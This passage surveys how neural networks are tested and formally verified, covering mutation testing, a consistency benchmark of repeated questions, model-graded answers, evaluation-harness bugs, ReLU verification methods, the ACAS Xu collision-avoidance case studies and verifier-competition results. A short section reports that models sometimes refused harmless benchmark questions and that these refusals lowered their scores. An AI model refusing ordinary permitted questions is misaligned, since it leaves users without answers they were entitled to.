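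Kim and colleagues recommend judging tests by the faults they find, including faults planted on purpose. Planting faults to check the tests is called mutation testing. In a conventional program, a tool might change "less than" to "at most" and check whether any test then fails. If one does, the tests have "killed" the altered program, which is called a mutant. For a neural network, the tool imitates mistakes that developers make when they set up training, and produces a faulty network from each. In one experiment with 101 mutants, the ordinary test pictures killed 44, and slightly altered copies killed 46. The altered copies had not changed any of the original network's answers, so a tester looking only for immediate errors would have discarded them. A difference of two mutants does not show that the altered pictures are better, but the result contradicts the assumption that they are worthless.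 The method takes a lot of computation because each mutant needs its own training run, and its results are useful only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones.

### Repeated runs and close variants

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures how consistently models answer the same question and close variants of it. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Typical tasks are to count the mugs without steam in a picture or to list the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Unlike a metamorphic test, the benchmark needs an oracle, because every variant has its own reference answer. The questions are easy enough for people to provide one.

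Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of *n* answers are right, the single-try score is *c*/*n*. The chance that four answers drawn from the *n* are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(*n*, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *c*. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on four. To get the score for a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for its four questions, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

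The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on families. Scores on families, the stricter measure, also varied more between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on families (63.0% against 92.4%).

Some of this drop occurs because 16 attempts offer more chances to fail than one. If every answer had an independent 3.2% chance of being wrong, as Gemini 4 Neon's single-try score might suggest, only about 59% of families would be entirely correct. The model actually scored 85.8% because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right on some runs. Testers can find the second kind of fault by repeating a question, but they need variants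 of the question to find the first kind, since the version they repeat may be one the model always gets right.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. People found the questions harder than the benchmark's name suggests. Individual human raters were right 91% of the time on the original questions in the final set, even though the team had already removed questions that fewer than three of four raters could answer. Models were weakest at visual perception, which accounted for 73% of their wrong answers, while people did best on visual questions. A person who checks a few answers and finds the task easy may therefore trust the model too much.

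### When a model marks the answers

Kelly and colleagues had 58,752 answers to grade, six from each of 18 models to each of 544 questions, so they used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each one with the reference answer. They then used Claude Fable 5.2 to audit the answers marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of these as possibly right, or 0.3% of all answers, which suggests that Gemini rarely rejected good answers. Because the audit covered only answers marked wrong, it could not show how often Gemini accepted bad ones.

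Two models also sorted the wrong answers by cause and agreed on 84% of the cases. They agreed less on details, with one classing 40% of the failures as near misses and the other 32%. As in differential testing, models that agree may share a mistake, and both of these models were among the 18 under test. Marking is much easier for a model that has a reference answer. When there is none, such as when the clinic wants to know whether a reply to a patient is considerate, the marking model has to supply the standard itself, and the oracle problem returns. The clinic can then have staff mark a random sample, including answers the model accepted, and count how often they disagree with the model.

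Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as errors because the questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of its runs, but counting those refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points, since one refusal in 16 answers is enough to fail a family. In a benchmark of dangerous requests, refusals would count as successes.

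### Regression tests after an update

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* cites the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which makes such tests especially important for AI software. The change may also come from outside the product. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google retired one of the models they had used, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and redirected its requests to a newer model. A product that relied on the old model would have begun to behave differently without any change to its own code.

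A model's settings can affect its test results as much as the choice of model. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score for mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score for vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A team that tested the low setting only on vision tasks would have missed the much larger drop on the other tasks.

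The usual protection is a fixed set of questions that the team runs before and after every change. The team should compare results question by question, since a new version of the triage assistant could match the old one's overall accuracy and still miss chest pains that the old one caught. It also needs enough runs to tell a real decline from chance, using confidence bounds. A set that stays fixed for years becomes less useful, because patients begin to ask about other things and developers tune the system to the questions they know.

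### Faults in the test software

The programs that run these tests can be wrong too. An evaluation harness is software that loads the questions, sends them to a model, scores the answers and reports the result. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 open-source harnesses and sorted 16,560 issues that users and developers had reported on GitHub. They sorted most of the issues with the help of a language model, after checking its labels against their own. Missing features accounted for 24.3% of the issues, poor documentation for 20.3% and errors in calculations for 8.3%.

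That last group is smaller but more dangerous, because the harness still prints a plausible number. Zhao and colleagues describe several cases:

- One harness gave the model Llama-2-7B a score of 0.615 or 0.070 on the same quiz, depending on which of two programs ran the model.
- A summarisation score came out close to 1.0, the maximum, until a user compared it with published results.
- In a test of social bias, the harness assumed that the "unknown" answers were always in certain positions, and misclassified over 8,000 answers when someone used a dataset with a different arrangement.

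The true number of such errors is uncertain because issue reports contain only the faults that somebody noticed and come mainly from popular projects. Few harnesses help users notice faults. Only 22.8% can report the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% can alert users when a score drops between runs.

Zhao and colleagues recommend testing the scoring code with the same methods that testers use on models. In one of their cases, a widely used library had a faulty function for "intersection over union", which measures how well the area a model marks in a picture matches the true object. The function should have divided the overlap by the total area that either the marks or the object cover, but it divided by the area of the object alone. If the object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 400, including those 100, the right score is 25%, but the function returned 100%. A metamorphic test would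 have caught the fault by checking that the score goes down when the tester marks extra pixels outside the object. The tester would not need to know the right score for any picture.

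## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

A tester can check a road-sign classifier on 10,000 darkened photographs, but these cover only a tiny part of the ways light can change a picture. A neural network verifier deals with a whole set of inputs at once. Given a trained network *f*, a set *X* of inputs, and a condition on the output, it tries to prove that *f*(*x*) meets the condition for every *x* in *X*, or to find a counterexample.

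Local robustness fits this form. Suppose the classifier computes a score for each kind of sign, picks the highest, and labels a photograph *x*₀ "stop". If each pixel may change by at most *ε*, then *X* contains every picture *x* with

|*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*,

and the condition is that the score for "stop" minus the score for any other sign stays above zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, treat this as a minimisation. If the smallest value that the difference takes anywhere in *X* is above zero, the property holds. A verifier does not need to find that smallest value exactly, because any proven lower limit above zero is enough.

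### Why the problem is hard

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, perhaps with a constant. If that were all, the output would be a linear function of the input, and a computer could find its largest value over a box of inputs almost instantly. But each unit then applies an activation function to its sum *z*. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

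ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

A ReLU unit passes its input *z* through unchanged if *z* is positive and outputs 0 if *z* is negative. If *z* is positive for every network input in the set *X*, the verifier can replace the unit's output with *z*. If *z* is always negative, it can replace the output with 0. If the sign of *z* is uncertain, the verifier has to consider both linear cases. Each such unit can double the number of cases, so *n* of them give up to 2ⁿ. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

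A cleverer method might avoid going through the cases, but the problem is hard in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even when the conditions on the inputs and outputs are linear. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method solves these problems quickly in every case. Here, checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it.

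To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues built networks that encode a standard hard problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "*a* or *b* or *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. "Not *a*" is 1 − *a*. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A network that adds up the results for *n* clauses outputs *n* exactly when all of them are true, so a verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach *n* would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

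### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both lie between −1 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* is at most 3, and someone else that it is at most 2.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each number. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4. This proves neither claim. The limit is loose because *y* could reach 4 only if *x*₂ were 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, and interval arithmetic does not record that both units receive the same *x*₂.

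A linear bound keeps this connection. For *z* between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *z*/2 + 1.

Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two *x*₂ terms cancel, which proves that *y* is at most 3 but leaves the claim of 2.5 undecided. The verifier can settle that claim by splitting on the signs of both units, which makes the network linear in each case.

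| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *y* equals | Upper limit on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| not negative | not negative | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| not negative | negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| negative | not negative | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is 2, which the network reaches at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0. Splitting therefore proves that *y* is at most 2.5. It would also refute a claim that *y* is at most 1.5, with (1, 0) as the counterexample. The linear bound alone cannot refute such a claim, because it shows only that the maximum is 3 or lower.

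Branch and bound combines the two methods and splits only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose the verifier splits on *x*₁ + *x*₂ first. Where this sum is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and the linear bound on *h*₂ gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so no further split is needed. Where the sum is zero or positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier must also split on the other unit, which makes three final cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of uncertain units, closing a branch early can remove a huge number of cases.

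### How real verifiers work

**Constraint solving.** Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, searches for a counterexample by solving constraints. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. To test the claim that *y* < 2.5, it would look for an input with *y* ≥ 2.5. At first it allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, so it might try *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 1.25 without regard to the network's inputs. Repairing both units then requires *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1.25, so *x*₁ = 1.25, which is outside its range. The program tries other repairs, and splits a unit into its two cases only after several repairs have failed (five in the experiments). Here every case ends in a contradiction, so no counterexample exists.

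Putting off the splits made a large difference. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple problems on aircraft-control networks, allowing four hours per problem. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each and one solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Its developers often found that after it split about 10% of the units, tighter bounds fixed the signs of the rest. Its successor, Marabou, also uses constraint solving. The method is sound and complete.

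**Mixed-integer programming.** This method gives each uncertain unit a switch *b* that must be 0 or 1. For a unit *h* = ReLU(*z*) in the worked network, the constraints are

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ 2*b*, *h* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *b*).

The constraints force *h* = *z* when *b* = 1 and *h* = 0 when *b* = 0. An optimisation program can then search for the largest *y*, temporarily allowing the switches to take fractional values. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2*h* ≤ *z* + 2, which is the linear bound again. This method is also sound and complete, but large networks need too many switches.

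**Abstract interpretation.** Here the verifier pushes a simple shape that contains all the inputs through the network, layer by layer, and checks the shape that comes out. One such shape is the zonotope, which describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that vary between −1 and 1. In the worked network, ReLU(*z*) always lies between *z*/2 and *z*/2 + 1. The verifier can therefore write each unit as *z*/2 + 1/2 + *e*/2, with a new term *e* for each unit. The result is

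*y* = *x*₁ + 1 + *e*₁/2 + *e*₂/2,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches the linear bound, while the lower one is loose, since *y* is never negative. Star sets add linear inequalities to the description of the shape. They can follow a ReLU exactly if the verifier cuts the set in two wherever a sign is uncertain.

A single pass with a loose shape is sound but incomplete, and tools recover completeness by refining the shape. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes and can split a problem into parts, and nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV first checks sample inputs for a counterexample, then uses loose sets, and computes exact sets only if those fail and the problem is small enough.

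**Bound propagation with branch and bound** is the method used by α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verifier competition. The program starts at the output and substitutes linear bounds backwards through the layers until it has a bound in terms of the inputs, as in the hand calculation above. Graphics processors can do this for many branches at once. The α and β stand for numbers that the program adjusts to tighten the bounds.

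The number *α* is the slope of a lower bound for an uncertain unit, ReLU(*z*) ≥ *αz*, which holds for any *α* between 0 and 1. In the worked network, setting *α* = 1 for both units gives *y* ≥ 2*x*₁, which can be as low as −2. Setting *α* = 0 gives *y* ≥ 0, which is the exact lower limit. In a larger network the best slope differs from unit to unit, so the program improves the slopes step by step, using the same kind of gradient calculation as in training. *Fast and Complete* (2020) combined such a procedure with branch and bound and reported speeds up to five times those of earlier verifiers.

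The number *β* brings in what the verifier learns from a split. Take the branch of the worked network in which both sums are negative. Adding them shows that 2*x*₁, and therefore *x*₁, is negative. But simple bound propagation ignores the splits and still allows *x*₁ to be as large as 1. Subtracting *β* times each negative sum can only raise a number, so for any *β* ≥ 0,

*x*₁ ≤ *x*₁ − *β*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *β*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = (1 − 2*β*)*x*₁.

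With *β* = 1/2 the right-hand side is 0, so the verifier has recovered the limit. If a later unit in the same branch required *x*₁ to be at least 0.5, the verifier could show that the branch contains no inputs and drop it. Wang and colleagues found that adding *β* made verification up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a conventional linear solver. A poor choice of *α* or *β* loosens the bound but never makes it false. The full method is complete for ReLU networks. If the user stops it early, the bound it has reached is still sound, though it may not be enough to decide whether the property holds.

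Much of a verifier's running time depends on which unit it splits next. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), many verifiers by default use a quick calculation to estimate how much splitting each unit would tighten the bound, then split the unit with the largest estimate. A refined version repeats the calculation more carefully for a shortlist of units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, so the families of methods overlap in practice.

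Soundness here assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. Certified training reduces a provable upper limit on the error in a whole region around each training example, rather than the error on the example alone. Kaulen and colleagues report that CORA, for instance, can train a network by passing batches of zonotopes through it.

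This training tends to leave fewer units with an uncertain sign. If the first unit of the worked network were ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2), the sum inside it would never be negative, and a verifier could treat the unit as linear. But a network needs the bends in its ReLUs to draw complicated boundaries between classes, and a unit that is always on has no bend in that region. Networks trained this way usually classify ordinary inputs less accurately than networks trained for accuracy alone, and the gap in accuracy tends to grow with *ε*. For a clinic or a carmaker, a robustness proof may not be worth a higher error rate on the inputs that occur in practice. Randomised smoothing, an alternative for large classifiers, gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

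### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it chooses one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Its designers had calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted to replace the table because it took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers would need a version below about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. The team therefore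 trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft would lose their vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.47 with the table.

Simulation could not rule out a bad advisory in a situation that fell between the simulated ones, so Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the 45 networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. In these properties, the "intruder" is the other aircraft.

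| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
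| 4. The same holds if the intruder is ahead and flying away more slowly than the aircraft behind it | 42 | Proved |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
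| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. A nearby intruder leads to "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. For property 8, the counterexample was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the fault was in the specification. The developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their last advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

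The proofs also cover less than the short descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast. The proofs still required heavy computation. Property 1 took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, though that is far fewer splits than 2³⁰⁰.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network. For one input, they found that changing each value by at most 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. For another input, they proved that even changes of up to 0.1 could not alter the advisory. That proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 to the same input.

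### When the network steers

None of the ten properties guarantees that two aircraft stay apart. Each advisory makes the aircraft turn, which changes the network's input a second later, and a series of advisories that are each reasonable on their own can still end in a collision. To prove safety, a verifier has to analyse the network and the aircraft together, as a closed loop.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe each step of such a system as

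*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + (*F*(*x*ₜ) + *B* *u*(*x*ₜ) + *e*) *δ*,

where *x*ₜ is the state of the vehicle, *F* its own motion, *u* the network's command, *B* the effect of that command, *e* a disturbance such as wind, and *δ* the length of the step. The verifier starts with a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every possible state after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

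Errors build up from one step to the next. If a verifier encloses its sets in upright boxes, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box with twice the area. The next step then starts from the whole box, including states that the vehicle can never reach. Eventually the sets may include an unsafe state that no real path reaches, which makes the result inconclusive.

Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used this approach to prove the safety of networks modelled on the ACAS X family, assuming limits on how the aircraft move. Looser limits led to potentially unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the prototype itself safe at every speed it was designed for. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory,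 and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Their program works backwards from all possible near-collisions, which it divides into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, it computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checks whether the networks would have given the required command there. It repeats this until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are so far apart that the system is not yet active. The program rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which keeps the number of states finite and means that it only has to run the networks, whatever their size.

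Bak and Tran's method found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed them without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. When they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the system was safe. But this proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and only to collisions at one-second intervals. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a case where the original networks led to a collision.

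They also looked for failures by random simulation. With both aircraft starting at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. In 150 million encounters of this second type, no failure occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The collision at 964 feet per second was also of the second type, so simulation would have been very unlikely to reveal it.

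Step-by-step analysis also covers only a fixed length of time, but a cruise-control system has to be safe however long the journey lasts. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by splitting the proof in two. They start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. For cruise control, full braking is always permitted, but acceleration is permitted only under conditions that keep the car from hitting the one in front. The first part of the proof uses an invariant, like the one for insertion sort, to show that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe forever. The second part shows that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. This part doesn't involve the vehicle's motion and has the same form as the problem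 at the start of this section, with the invariant defining *X* and the envelope supplying the condition.

The conditions usually involve curves, which standard verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines, then check exactly whether each apparent counterexample is real. They applied the method to networks that tell pilots to climb or descend, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. For an intruder in level flight, they proved that two of the eight networks were safe, the ones used when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six each had thousands of unsafe regions. In one such region, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

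This method needs a proven envelope, which someone has to supply for each kind of vehicle. Step-by-step analysis does not need one, and it has become faster. Akinwande and colleagues apply branch and bound to the network and the vehicle's motion together, splitting both uncertain units and ranges of the vehicle's state. Their tool solved a 50-step cruise-control problem in half a second, while the other tools that solved it took 10 to 111 seconds.

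The specification holds in eight of a standard set of 12 problems, and the tool proved six of these. CORA was faster on three problems in which the vehicle turns, because zonotopes follow a rotating set more closely than upright boxes do. None of the six tools in the comparison could prove the other two, which involve a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft.

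## How large are the networks that can be verified, and can the verifiers be trusted?

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and in 2017 Reluplex took days to check some of their properties. The best public record of progress since then is VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ranks 13 tools, up from seven in 2025.

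### How the competition works

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. All networks use the ONNX file format, and all properties are written in the VNN-LIB language. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of roughly equal cost.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it gives no answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If a tool guesses and is right with probability *p*, it gains on average

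10*p* − 150(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above 93.75%. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and count a negative total as zero.

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample. If it violates the property, any claimed proof was false. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, a claimed proof counts as correct, so a false proof can go unpenalised.

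| Place | Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 52.7% | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 60.7% | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 49.7% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |
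| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 46.2% | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 40.9% | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 16.6% | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

The last column counts false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so its 955 errors are not all false proofs. NeuralSAT, second in 2025, would have come third without its penalties. It solved 89% of a sentence-classification benchmark, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to zero.

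### Size and difficulty

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and at least 80% in nine of the others. A selection shows how loosely size and difficulty are related.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |
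| Artificial networks with two inputs | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

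The ACAS Xu row shows real progress, with three tools settling all 186 checks, each within 116 seconds. VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it has only 18 instances, and some allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few units with an uncertain sign. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in under half a minute each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three.

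The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16 but much harder to verify. Each pixel may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Splitting on signs makes a ReLU network linear, but it doesn't make a transformer linear, because the transformer's attention mechanism multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had to shrink the transformers to two or three layers, and these models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The team also removed images that a simple method could already prove robust, so the 61.5% is a score on selected hard cases.

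Large networks are easier to verify when they have few inputs, because the verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. This is how verifiers can handle the artificial networks with two inputs and 67 million parameters. The difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. ReluSplitter, a program used to create another benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more units of uncertain sign. Bright solved all except seven of the ordinary ACAS Xu instances, but only 68% of ReluSplitter's.

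For the traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved a single property. α,β-CROWN's 80% consists of 36 counterexamples, and the other nine instances remain open.

A fairer estimate for typical images comes from six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network, and timed out on 5% overall and 14% for the worst network. One classifier labelled 83.5% of images correctly and was proven robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255 on 66.0%. For a similar network trained and tested with changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

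Language models are far beyond this range. Llama-2-7B, a small one from 2023, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Some newer open models have over a trillion. Faster computers alone will not make networks this large verifiable, because verifiers also run out of memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes splitting the verification of a large network into a series of smaller problems, each based on assumptions that the method must also justify.

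### How a sound method can give a false proof

Like Reluplex, most verifiers are sound only if arithmetic is exact, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Suppose part of a network computes

*y* = (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In real-number arithmetic, the formula *y* = (100,000,000 + *x*) − 100,000,000 simplifies to *y* = *x*, so a verifier can prove that *y* is at least 0.5 whenever *x* lies between 0.5 and 1. But a program that computes this formula in the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, returns 0, because adding *x* to 100,000,000 does not change the stored number. The proven bound therefore does not hold for the program.

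Researchers have deliberately produced false proofs of this kind. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) searched for and found inputs to a trained network that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that misled an incomplete verifier.

Both the verifier and the network round numbers. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, but not on the GPUs that make verification fast. The deployed network also rounds, and its result depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues saw counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*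 therefore focuses on verifying the network's code, with tools that model floating-point arithmetic.

To allow for rounding errors, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so a true property could be counted as false. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged, its output is at most 1 for all inputs up to 1, but with a small tolerance the input 1.00005 counts as a counterexample. The choice of tolerance also changed the error counts. In 2025, SobolBox had 55 wrong answers under the main scoring and 437 under a stricter alternative.

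Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any claimed proof. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool. That program also rounds, so borderline verdicts are repeatable but still depend on the software.

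### Testing the verifiers and checking their proofs

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, and a competition can expose them only on problems where a false proof would be noticed. One 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like the networks used in the proof that verification is hard. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples planted so that the usual gradient-based search rarely finds them.

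SoundnessBench had 60 instances in 2026. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found valid counterexamples for 45 of them, vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT for seven. Five tools agreed on proofs for 14 others. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, all on instances with a confirmed counterexample. α,β-CROWN's only error was on the one instance that no tool settled. Nobody had found a valid counterexample that would refute a proof there, so the error was probably an invalid counterexample.

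An unsound tool can score very well on a benchmark without planted counterexamples. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, taking up to 100 seconds each. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127. ACT's transformer proofs are hard to believe, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with counterexamples that a search could find. No tool refuted ACT, so it got full marks. Discarding its result would leave the top two places unchanged.

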